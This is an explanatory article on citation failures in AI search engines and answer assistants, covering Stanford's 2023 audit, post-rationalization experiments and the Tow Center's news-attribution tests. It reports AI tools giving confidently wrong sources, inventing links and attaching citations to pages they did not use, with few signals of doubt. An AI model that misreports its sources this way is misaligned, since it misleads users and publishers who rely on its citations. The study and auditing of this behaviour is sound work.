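# Misattributed and unsupported citations in AI search engines and answer assistants

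## How AI answer tools cite sources and how a citation can fail

An answer assistant is an AI tool that searches the web and answers questions in its own words, with links to web pages as evidence. The term covers generative search engines such as Perplexity, chatbots with a search function such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Like footnotes, the links let readers check a claim. Since 2023, computer scientists, journalists and broadcasters have checked these links in large numbers and found many that lead to a page that does not contain the claim, to the wrong publisher, or to no page at all.

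A citation can fail even when the linked page looks relevant. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), a Stanford University audit, gives an early example from one tool's answer to a question about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. According to the answer, Webb had captured "the first direct image of an exoplanet" (a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun) as well as the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region in the Eagle Nebula. Two links followed the sentence. The first opened a NASA page headed "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet", which Liu and colleagues marked as giving no support.

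The page is about a different achievement. In a release with that title, NASA reports that astronomers used Webb to confirm a planet called LHS 475 b. Their evidence was a dip in the star's light as the planet passed in front of it, which they observed twice. The picture of the planet at the top of the release is an artist's illustration. NASA's statement that Webb's spectrograph "captured the planet easily and clearly" may have contributed to the error, because a language model could plausibly misinterpret it as describing a photograph, though nobody outside the company that ran the tool can tell whether this happened.

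As worded, the claim is also false. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first direct image of an exoplanet in 2004, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). Read charitably, the claim could mean that Webb had taken its own first image of an exoplanet. That may well be true, since Republic World (2022) was already reporting in September 2022 that Webb was imaging exoplanets, but the cited page doesn't support either reading.

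### From question to cited answer

Most answer assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. The documents are supposed to keep the answer current and give the reader sources to check. The process has several steps, and each can cause a different kind of citation error.

The first step is choosing whether to search or to answer from the model alone. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Without a search, the model has only the information stored in its weights during training, which researchers loosely call its memory, and it reconstructs any reference from that. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out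 that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search component, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

When the tool does search, it typically rewrites the question. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025". It may also draw on saved memories, so if a user who once mentioned being vegan asks for restaurants nearby, it searches for vegan ones. In a guide for website owners, Google calls its version "query fan-out" and gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which becomes several simultaneous searches, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Rewriting is sensible, but the new query can drift from the question.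 A wrong year brings up outdated pages, and two people who type the same words may get answers based on different sources.

The queries then go to a search index. Google uses its own ranking systems, while OpenAI sometimes sends queries to outside search providers, including Bing for Enterprise and Edu workspaces (OpenAI, *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*). The best page may be missing from the results. ChatGPT's search can include a site only if the site allows OpenAI's crawler, so when a publisher blocks the crawler, the results can omit its articles but include copies of them on other sites. For some questions, there may be no good page to find. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) uses the term "data voids" for unusual or nonsensical searches with little reliable material behind them, where low-quality or satirical pages can surface. Google says it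 has made changes to limit this.

A model rarely gets whole pages. Wallat and colleagues built a small system of this kind for an experiment. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and put the article's title at the start of each. For every question, their software fetched 30 passages by keyword matching, a second program reordered them by relevance, and the model received the top five. Commercial systems surely differ in detail, but any system that selects passages can separate a statement from the text that qualifies it, such as a date, the words "critics claim", or a correction two paragraphs later.

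The model then writes an answer, which can draw on the passages in its input, on its training, or on both. It may combine two passages into a claim that neither contains. Nelson Liu, the lead researcher of the Stanford audit, says in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) that the tools did fairly well when they could copy directly from a page and struggled when they had to combine several. Google acknowledges that its AI Mode, a search feature that answers longer and more complex questions, may misinterpret web content or miss context.

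Answer tools attach links in two broad ways. The model can produce citation markers as it writes, or the system can write the text first and then look for a page to go with each sentence (after-the-fact citation). *C²-Cite* (2026), a proposal for training models to cite as they write, describes this approach as efficient but dependent on how precisely the model follows its formatting instructions; after-the-fact citation requires more computation. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two, mostly with one small open model. They found that after-the-fact methods generally attached more of the sources they should have, while citing during writing suited tasks where precision mattered most. After-the-fact citation typically fails because the system searches for text that resembles the sentence, finds a page with the right topic and names,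 and links to it whether or not the claim is there.

It is often unclear which method a product uses. Google writes that AI Mode can find additional supporting pages "while responses are being generated", which could mean either that the model uses those pages to write the response or that the system matches them to text already written.

Outsiders see only the question they typed, the answer and the links, and in ChatGPT sometimes a panel of further sources. The companies describe query rewriting through examples they have chosen. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, models the process as a chain of functions (deciding whether to search, retrieving, ranking and generating), each with its own element of chance. Martinez notes that web publishers generally cannot observe the full set of retrieved pages, the ranking scores or the model's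 internal states. Auditors mostly cannot either. Someone who finds that the NASA page does not support the claim about Webb can prove the failure but still not know whether the search missed a better page, the passage lost its context, the model misstated what it retrieved, or the system added the link after writing the answer. Liu wrote of the tools of 2023 that it was "not clear how often these models directly rely on what was retrieved".

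### Kinds of failure

The audits use different names for types of bad citation, but most of the bad citations they count fall into eight kinds. The examples marked as invented do not come from an audit.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | A factual statement has no link. | The Webb answer opens with a sentence about the telescope's purpose, and no link follows it. |
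| Unsupported citation | The link opens a real page that does not contain the claim, or contradicts it. | The NASA page on LHS 475 b, as evidence for a "first direct image". |
| Partial support | The page backs one part of the statement and not the rest. | The second link in the Webb answer, a CNN page about the Pillars of Creation. |
| Altered or invented quotation | The words in quotation marks differ from what the person said, or nobody said them. | Invented: a mayor says "we may close the library", and the answer quotes her as saying "we will close the library". |
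| Wrong publisher | The answer credits an outlet that did not publish the material. | Invented: the answer credits a national broadcaster with a local newspaper's investigation. |
| Syndicated copy | The link goes to a republished version in place of the original. | Invented: a newspaper's report, linked only through its copy on Yahoo News. |
| Dead or invented link | The address opens no page, because the page has gone or because it never existed. | Invented: a plausible address on a magazine's site for an article the magazine never ran. |
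| Unsuitable source | The page supports the claim but is not credible enough for the question. | Invented: a safe drug dose, taken from the blog of a company that sells supplements. |

Altering a quotation and naming the wrong publisher are both misattribution, because the answer credits words or work to a person or outlet that did not produce them. This partly harms the person or outlet named. Citing a syndicated copy instead of the original is less serious for the reader, who can usually check the claim just as well against the copy. But the original publisher loses the visit and perhaps the credit, so a study of how these tools treat publishers has reason to count such a citation as an error, while a study of factual support does not.

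Missing citations are hard to count because someone has to decide which statements need one. Liu and colleagues asked for a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to some readers may be new to others. Counting links can also make an answer look well sourced when its key claim has no citation. Wallat and colleagues show a model's answer to a question about how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five links to the words "novel" and "the choice", which didn't help the person asking, and none to "three months", which was the answer.

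A citation can also support only part of a sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence which states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page supporting each half. Together the pages support the whole sentence, so the tool should not be marked down for using two sources. In the Webb answer, the two pages together still don't support the claim about the exoplanet image. The Stanford audit has to account for both situations in its two main measures, citation recall (the share of factual statements that their links fully support) and citation precision (the share of links that support their statement).

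### Existence, support, truth and use

Reports on AI citations tend to conflate four questions: whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the model used the page to write the sentence. A link can pass any one of these tests and fail another, except that a page must exist to support a claim or be read by a model.

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check, but it tells the reader the least. The NASA link in the Webb answer opened a real page on a reputable site. Invented references are relatively easy to spot, as Wallat and colleagues observe, but someone has to read a linked page to find that it lacks the claim.

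A citation supports a sentence if the cited page backs up what the sentence says, whether or not the sentence is true. Researchers also call this grounding. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's nightlife, which doesn't support the claim. A false claim can also have a supporting citation, because web pages contain errors and a tool can repeat them accurately. Suppose a satirical site announces that a town has outlawed umbrellas, and an assistant reports the ban as fact with a link to the site. The page supports the claim, but the claim is false. The same problem occurs when an assistant relies on last year's article to name a minister who has since resigned.

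For this reason, a figure for unsupported citations can't be converted into a figure for false answers. The umbrella story would pass an audit of grounding, and the Berlin answer would pass an audit of accuracy despite its nightlife link. A separate check of source suitability would flag the satirical site, but also a correct drug dose cited to a supplement seller.

Use is the hardest of the four to establish. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the page was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. If the Berlin answer cites a page that says Berlin is the capital, the model may have taken the fact from that page, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its training and then attached the page because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The answer and the link look identical in both cases.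 *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the belief that a cited document influenced the sentence as a critical but unverified assumption.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the documents it cites. They had Command R+, a Cohere model built for retrieval-augmented generation, answer questions with citations. Then they copied a short phrase from an answer, typically a name such as "Emperor penguin", into another document that had no bearing on the claim, and asked the same question again. If the model cited only documents it had relied on, the added phrase should have made no difference. The model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when it was a random document, and 57 percent of the time when it was one the model had identified as relevant but had not originally cited.

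Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then pasted the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode unrelated to Ledger or the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the input.

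They also added a control that the earlier study lacked, a run with nothing planted. When an answer already cited a passage for some other sentence, the model cited the doctored version somewhere in its new answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases. Without the planted words it cited the passage in every case, so the high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the effect was real but much smaller than 57 percent, at 9 to 15 percent on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia and about 3 percent on a fourth drawn from the wider web.

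Both experiments measure how easily a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, and neither gives a rate for commercial answer assistants. A model that cites a document because of planted words might still have used its sources properly when nobody had tampered with them. Wallat and colleagues also caution that the test assumes the insertion does not change how the model arrives at its answer. The 57 percent is therefore best treated as evidence that post-rationalization happens, but it is poor evidence of how often.

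How much it matters whether a tool used the page it cites depends on the reader's purpose. For someone checking a single sentence, it is enough that the claim is true and the cited page supports it. Use matters more for predicting what the tool will do when the web and the model's training disagree, such as after a change in the law. A model that writes from memory and adds citations afterwards will keep giving the old answer with a new link beside it. Testing whether a model uses its sources requires control over the documents it receives. Outside auditors of commercial assistants usually lack that control, so they can only open the links, read the pages and check the claims elsewhere.

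## Stanford's 2023 audit of four generative search engines

The Stanford audit that marked the Webb answer also introduced citation recall and citation precision. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. None of the four products survives in the form they tested. Neeva closed its search engine within months, Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot, and Perplexity and You.com, the company behind YouChat, have moved to newer models. The audit's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the error rates of current tools.

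The definitions have lasted better. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with introducing the two measures, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues still score models on versions of them in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026).

### Questions, annotators and the test of support

Each tool received the same 1,450 questions. Seven hundred were old Google searches from NaturalQuestions, a research collection that pairs searches with answers from Wikipedia where possible. Another 300 came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of these were posts from before July 2018, and half were new posts that the researchers sent to the tools within five minutes of posting, before a search engine could have indexed the thread. The remaining 450 were how-to searches based on WikiHow titles ("cut avocado"), debate questions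 written by a language model, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Could the EU learn anything from the Roman Empire?"

Liu and colleagues entered every question in a separate browser session so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. Three of the tools answered almost every question. NeevaAI, whose answers appeared on an ordinary page of search results, gave no answer to 22.7 percent of them. The four tools gave nearly 5,500 answers in all. The study left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave in-line citations at the time.

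The annotators were 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who had passed a trial on five sample answers. They first read each answer with its citations hidden and rated its fluency and how "helpful and informative" it was, both on five-point scales. They then set aside sentences that made no claim about the outside world, such as an offer to tell the user more, before opening the citation links.

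Liu and colleagues judged support with a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). The annotator puts "according to the cited pages" in front of the sentence and asks whether an ordinary reader, who knows the question and the rest of the answer, would agree with the resulting statement. "According to this NASA page, Webb has captured the first direct image of an exoplanet" fails the test. An annotator can see that without knowing astronomy, which is a large part of the test's appeal. Liu and colleagues measured support rather than truth because they considered truth too difficult to settle for all but the simplest claims.

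Some of the failures do not reflect errors in the text. According to the notes published with their data, Liu and colleagues counted a link as giving no support if the page would not open, if the sentence was too unclear to judge, or if the page both supported and refuted the sentence.

### Citation recall, citation precision and F1

The two measures have different denominators. Recall counts sentences, and precision counts links:

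- Citation recall = fully supported factual sentences ÷ all factual sentences
- Citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

A link to a page that supports the whole sentence always counts towards precision. A link to a page that supports only part of the sentence counts if the cited pages together support all of it and no single page does. Both links in the cycling example therefore count, but the CNN link in the Webb answer does not.

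Liu and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary answer of three sentences and eight links. The letters are added here.

| Sentence | Links with full support | Links with partial support | Links with no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each sentence has a page that fully supports it, so recall is 3 ÷ 3, or 100 percent. For precision, the three links with full support count. The two with partial support don't, because another page already supports the whole of sentence A and the whole of sentence C. That makes 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 percent. A reader of this answer could verify everything in it, but would open a lot of useless pages on the way. (The rule is a little harsh on the partial links, which would do a reader no harm.)

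F1 combines the two measures into one score by taking their harmonic mean:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 2 × 0.375 × 1 ÷ 1.375, or about 55 percent, while an ordinary average would be 69 percent. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a tool can't get a good F1 by citing many sources for every sentence, or by giving one citation that clearly supports its sentence and leaving the rest uncited.

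### What the annotators found

On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported their sentence. People often restate the first figure, called recall, loosely. In the subheading of its own article, Stanford HAI wrote that half of the "responses" lack supportive citations, but recall is measured by sentence, and a sentence counts as unsupported even if the cited pages support all but one detail.

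Both averages cover four very different tools. The last column gives BLEU, which measures how closely a sentence's wording matches the passage that supports it. Higher scores mean closer copying. The bottom row is calculated from the other rows.

| Tool | Usefulness (1–5) | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 44.1 |
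| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 28.6 |
| Average of four | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | 31.3 |
| Average without YouChat | 4.46 | 65.0% | 78.1% | 70.4% | 32.1 |

YouChat lowers the mean recall by 13.5 points, to 51.5 percent, though no tool in the audit scored near that figure. Without YouChat, nearly two thirds of sentences are fully supported, so the well-known claim that only half are depends heavily on including it. Precision depends less on YouChat and averages 78.1 percent without it. Bing Chat is the outlier on precision, since the other three tools average 69.4 percent.

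Liu and colleagues released 11,037 judgments of individual citations. The cited page fully supported the sentence in 72.9 percent of them, supported part of it in 17.2 percent, and gave no support in 9.9 percent. The last share could be somewhat low, because the released set may omit pages that would not open. Still, the typical weak citation of 2023 seems to have been a page on the right subject that supported only part of the sentence, which a reader is unlikely to notice without reading the page.

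The annotators' reliability was decent but not excellent. Three workers marked each answer in a sample of 250, and pairs of them agreed more than 82 percent of the time on every kind of judgment. Two people assigning the three support labels at random, in the proportions above, would agree about 57 percent of the time.

The type of question mattered too, more for recall than for precision. These figures are averages over the four tools.

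| Questions | Number | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia | 300 | 63.4% | 77.4% |
| Google searches with only a longer answer on Wikipedia | 300 | 53.6% | 74.8% |
| Google searches with no answer in the collection | 100 | 53.4% | 73.5% |
| WikiHow keywords | 150 | 52.5% | 78.7% |
| Explain Like I'm Five, old posts | 150 | 48.5% | 73.2% |
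| Explain Like I'm Five, new posts | 150 | 46.0% | 71.3% |
| Debate questions | 150 | 47.9% | 70.3% |
| All Souls essay questions | 150 | 44.3% | 67.8% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that recall depends on whether the search finds a page that answers the question directly. When it doesn't, the tool writes an answer anyway, and no page supports it. The essay questions are the clearest case, because hardly any web pages make comparisons such as the EU with the Roman Empire.

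The new Reddit posts made it possible to check whether tools did well on old posts simply by finding the original thread. Of the answers to old posts, 17.6 percent cited the forum, compared with less than 1 percent of answers to new ones. But recall was only 2.5 points higher for old posts, so this advantage can't have inflated the results by much.

The averages depend on the mix of questions, which included All Souls essay titles that people rarely type into a search engine. If the audit had used only searches with short factual answers, it would have found a recall of about 63 percent for the same four tools in the same month.

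### Did the more useful answers have worse citations?

The audit found a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness ratings and citation precision, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Liu and colleagues conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations. Liu told Stanford HAI that the most convincing statements are "the ones we should be most suspicious of".

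The correlation rests on four data points, one for each tool. Applying the standard formula to the usefulness and precision averages in the table gives −0.96. If usefulness and precision were unrelated, four points would still produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Liu and colleagues calculated three more correlations, between −0.53 and −0.84, and chance alone would produce correlations at least as strong as these between 16 and 47 percent of the time. The tools' average usefulness ratings also barely vary, differing by at most 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

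The result for recall is weaker still. Usefulness and recall have a correlation of −0.53 across the four tools, but +0.96 without YouChat. Among Bing Chat, NeevaAI and Perplexity, the tools with higher usefulness ratings left fewer sentences unsupported. Three data points are too few to prove anything either, but the reversal shows that the negative correlation depends on YouChat.

The points also compare different tools, so they don't show whether the more helpful of two answers from the same tool has worse citations. Across the twelve sets of questions, average usefulness and average precision are instead positively correlated (about +0.74), probably because easy questions get answers that are both more helpful and better cited. A proper test would compare individual answers within each tool on similar questions, and the released annotations contain the ratings needed to do this.

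The −0.96 correlation supports a modest claim about early 2023, that the tool with the most precise citations had the lowest usefulness rating and the tool with the least precise citations had the highest. This isn't enough evidence for the general advice to distrust a polished answer more than a clumsy one.

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to close copying. They had annotators paste in the sentences from each page that supported a claim, then compared these with the answer. A page almost always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. Their example is the essay question "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" Bing Chat copied lines from two pages about biological evolution and cited both correctly, but this didn't help someone asking about society. YouChat gave a fluent answer about society but cited no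 sources.

This explanation is convincing for Bing Chat, which had by far the highest BLEU score and the highest precision. The overall correlation between copying and precision is 0.80, but it is again based on only four data points, and the other tools don't fit well. Perplexity copied least, yet its precision was nine percentage points above YouChat's and slightly above NeevaAI's.

A later Stanford experiment gives better evidence, because it varied the writing style while keeping the sources the same. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions with direct quotations, then rewrite those answers more and more freely. Usefulness ratings rose as the text moved away from the quotations, but citation precision stayed between 95 and 100 percent. Precision was significantly lower for two systems that could attach citations after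 writing. Precise citation therefore doesn't require copied text, at least when the system selects its evidence before it writes. Liu and colleagues had described the trade-off as an observation about existing tools and thought a better tool could avoid it.

The share of sentences whose citations supported every claim fell as the systems wrote more freely. It was 43.4 percent when GPT-4 answered without sources and other software found pages afterwards, and 15.0 percent for Google Gemini with its "Double-check response" feature. Worledge and colleagues count a citation as precise if it supports at least one claim in the sentence. This rule is looser than the 2023 audit's, so their 95 percent precision isn't comparable to the audit's 74.5 percent, but comparisons between the systems in their study are unaffected.

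### How the rules of the audit shaped its scores

Liu and colleagues required a citation for every factual sentence, however obvious, partly because generated statements can be wrong. They add that whether a product displays every citation is a design choice. The rule affects only recall, and it lowers recall most for answers that make an argument. YouChat's answer about cooperation and competition opens by saying it is difficult to tell which force predominates and ends by saying that a combination of the two will continue to shape society. Both sentences count as unsupported, though most people would accept them without a footnote in a human's essay. Low recall on debate and essay questions therefore partly reflects how much of an answer is the tool's own commentary, and YouChat's 3.2 percent on the All Souls set is an extreme case. Worledge and colleagues kept the same rule, though they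 concede that what needs a citation depends on common knowledge and on the user.

Using whole sentences as the unit makes recall all-or-nothing. A sentence with four facts, three of them supported, scores the same as one that is entirely invented. Only links inside a sentence count for it, so if a tool writes a paragraph from one page and puts a single link at the end, every sentence but the last fails. The definitions would work for units of any size, and Liu and colleagues treat the sentence as a working choice for this study. The choice is practical because software can split text into sentences fairly consistently, whereas dividing a sentence into claims takes judgment. Later audits such as DeepTRACE and CiteTrace check claims one by one, and Wang and colleagues give half credit for partial support.

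The amount of text that counts as evidence also affects the results. Wang and colleagues divided documents into chunks of different lengths and asked models to cite the chunks. In one comparison using two-sentence chunks, a small model from Meta scored an F1 of 0.54 and a much larger one scored 0.40. With four-sentence chunks, the larger model scored higher. The Stanford annotators could look for support anywhere on the cited page, a lenient standard for the tools because a citation can pass even when users have to search the page for the supporting passage.

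The audit also judged only the first answer to each question. Separate browser sessions kept personalization out, but the audit didn't test whether a tool would give the same answer twice. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* criticises research on citation quality for ignoring this variation. The variation is probably substantial, since *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a comparison of Google's search results, AI Overviews and Gemini over 11,500 queries that found reduced consistency when the researchers repeated a query. Cost is a plausible reason for stopping at one answer, since the annotators earned a dollar for each answer with citations.

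A single run is good enough for the averages. Even if every answer scored either 0 or 100 percent, the standard error of a tool's mean over 1,450 questions would be only about 1.3 points. The gap of nearly 58 points in recall between Perplexity and YouChat is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the 1.1-point gap between Perplexity and NeevaAI, so the audit gives no good reason to rank one above the other.

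## The Tow Center's tests of whether AI search can identify a news article

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research center at Columbia University's journalism school, tested answer assistants by giving them passages copied from news articles and asking where each passage came from. The Stanford annotators had instead started from a sentence in an answer and checked whether the linked page supported it. Because the Tow Center's researchers knew the right answer to every question in advance, nobody had to judge whether a page supported a claim. However, the test covers only misattribution and bad links, so a tool could identify every article correctly and still misreport what the articles say.

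The center first ran the test on ChatGPT alone, in 2024, and then on eight tools in February 2025.

### ChatGPT search in November 2024

Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes the first test. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and took one quotation from each article. They used only quotations for which Google or Bing listed the source article in the top three results. To get full marks, ChatGPT had to give the right publisher, date and web address.

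ChatGPT gave a partly or entirely wrong answer 153 times. Only seven of its answers included a word such as "might" or an admission that it couldn't find the article.

Blocked access can't explain most of ChatGPT's failures. Some were to be expected, since 40 of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler. But even if ChatGPT got all 40 of those wrong, it also got 113 of the other 160 wrong, a failure rate of 71 percent.

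More than a third of the answers cited the wrong source. ChatGPT, for example, attributed a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* to a *Time* article published ten days earlier. Answers could also change when a question was repeated. Asked about a *Washington Post* article, ChatGPT first credited the *New York Times*, with the wrong date and no link, but got everything right on a second attempt. The researchers attributed this to temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's word choices. Differences in the search results could have had the same effect.

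OpenAI called the study "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology. The center replied that it had described its method and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. It released the data with the article.

### Eight tools and 1,600 queries

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, reported the larger test in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. It covered eight chatbots with live search: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and two versions of xAI's Grok. The researchers again chose 20 publishers, some of which blocked AI crawlers, had licensing deals with AI companies or were suing them. They picked ten articles from each publisher at random and chose an excerpt from each article by hand, using only excerpts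 for which Google listed the original in its first three results.

Each tool had to identify the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address. The researchers checked the article, publisher and address by hand and gave each response one of six labels.

| Label | When it applies | Part of the "incorrect" total? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The article, publisher and address are all right. | No |
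| Correct but Incomplete | Some are right and the rest are missing. | No |
| Partially Incorrect | Some are right and others are wrong. | Yes |
| Completely Incorrect | All three are wrong or missing. | Yes |
| Not Provided | The tool gives no information. | No |
| Crawler Blocked | The publisher disallows the tool's crawler. | No, since it describes the publisher's settings |

The tools together gave incorrect answers to more than 60 percent of the queries. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) explains that this total combines partially and completely incorrect answers, so an answer with the right headline and publisher but a dead link counts the same as one that gets everything wrong. Shorter accounts, such as the one in Fortune (2025), don't mention that the total includes partially incorrect answers.

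The 2024 test counted the publication date, but the researchers did not include it among the three things they checked this time. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, down from 153 partly or wholly wrong answers in November, but the change in scoring makes this poor evidence of improvement.

ChatGPT never declined to answer, and 134 of its 200 responses were wrong. It signalled doubt in only 15 responses, so it gave at least 119 wrong answers without any warning.

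Perplexity had the lowest reported error rate, 37 percent, and Grok 3 had the highest, 94 percent. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts. Gemini gave one completely correct response. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Error rates need to be reported with refusal rates, because a tool that declined every question would be useless but have an error rate of zero.

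### Invented and broken links

Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar found that it often invented an address even when it identified the right article. Under the scoring rules, the bad address alone makes such an answer partially incorrect. Grok 3's 94 percent error rate therefore overstates how often it failed to recognise an article, though readers still couldn't reach the article through an invented link.

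More than half of Gemini's responses also cited broken or invented addresses, while the problem was much rarer in the other six tools. All eight tools were tested on the same 200 articles, so moved or deleted pages probably don't explain the difference. More likely, the model wrote the addresses itself. Many news sites build addresses from the date and a few words of the headline, so a model trained on thousands of them can produce a convincing one for an article that its search never found.

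Grok 2, by contrast, tended to link to the publisher's home page. ChatGPT had done the same a year before. *‘I’m Unable to’* (2024), a Reuters Institute factsheet on how chatbots respond to requests for the latest news, found that 72 percent of ChatGPT's news-like outputs linked to an outlet's home page and only 10 percent to a specific story. A link to a home page tells the reader which site to search but doesn't confirm that the story exists.

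### Paid tools gave more right answers and more wrong ones

Perplexity Pro cost $20 a month at the time and Grok 3 cost $40. Each identified more excerpts correctly than its free counterpart but also had a higher error rate, which is possible because a tool can decline to answer instead of giving a right or wrong answer.

In an invented example, a free tool gets 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 30. A paid version gives the same answers but also attempts 20 of the questions that the free one declined, and gets half of those right. Its total is 50 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The paid version gives more wrong answers because it attempts harder questions, which it gets wrong more often than the rest, and not because it is worse at recognising articles.

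Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user checks the links. A user who opens every link gains ten correct sources and loses a little time on the bad ones, but one who copies the citation straight into an essay might reasonably prefer the tool that declined to answer. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar stress the second case, and argue that the wrong answers are hard to tell from the right ones because they sound definitive.

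The finding is based on two pairs of products. The Perplexity pair is the better evidence, and the Grok pair adds little. If Grok 3 was wrong 94 percent of the time, it gave at most about a dozen correct answers, and Grok 2 gave fewer. A difference that small could easily be chance. The two were also successive generations, so the comparison mixes the effect of paying with the effect of a new version.

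The Tow Center found something similar when it later asked chatbots to trace news photographs for Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). Turning on "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking", which make a tool work on a question for longer, produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

### Copies in place of originals

The tools sometimes cited syndicated copies on Yahoo News or AOL, or copies that other sites had taken without permission. An excerpt matches a copy just as well as it matches the original, so a search system needs another way to tell which came first.

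Blocking a crawler can make misattribution worse, because copies of the article on other sites stay searchable. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's republished version of one of the test articles. The *New York Times* had blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers and was suing the company when, in the 2024 test, ChatGPT attributed a quotation from a *Times* feature about an endangered whale to DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole article.

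AI search tools also cite the wrong source for articles from publishers that allow crawling. ChatGPT cited a site called *Government Technology* for an article by *MIT Technology Review*, which permitted the crawler at the time. The *Texas Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies of *Tribune* articles for three of the ten excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. Blocking can't be the cause in such cases. Either the search ranked the copy higher or the system didn't prioritize the original.

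The Tow Center had good reason to count these answers as errors, because the prompt asked for the original publisher. DMS Retail is also a bad source for readers, since a site that copies articles without permission may alter them.

A more recent study suggests that free substitutes for paywalled articles remain easy to find. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 140 Canadian news articles. The models had web search switched on, and a language model helped code their answers. They covered the content of paywalled articles almost as often as that of free ones (64 versus 70 percent). Bridgman and Owen attribute most of this to free coverage of the same stories elsewhere, though in some logged cases the models cited the paywalled address directly.

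### Licensing deals

A licensing deal typically gives an AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, so the company doesn't need to crawl the site. Readers might naturally expect this access to improve citations. OpenAI had announced its sixteenth and seventeenth such deals, with the Schibsted and Guardian media groups, in the same month as the test.

*Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately, but none of the two companies' tools got all ten of its excerpts right. The *San Francisco Chronicle* permitted OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT often cited the *New York Post* and *The Atlantic* inaccurately despite licensing deals and full crawler access.

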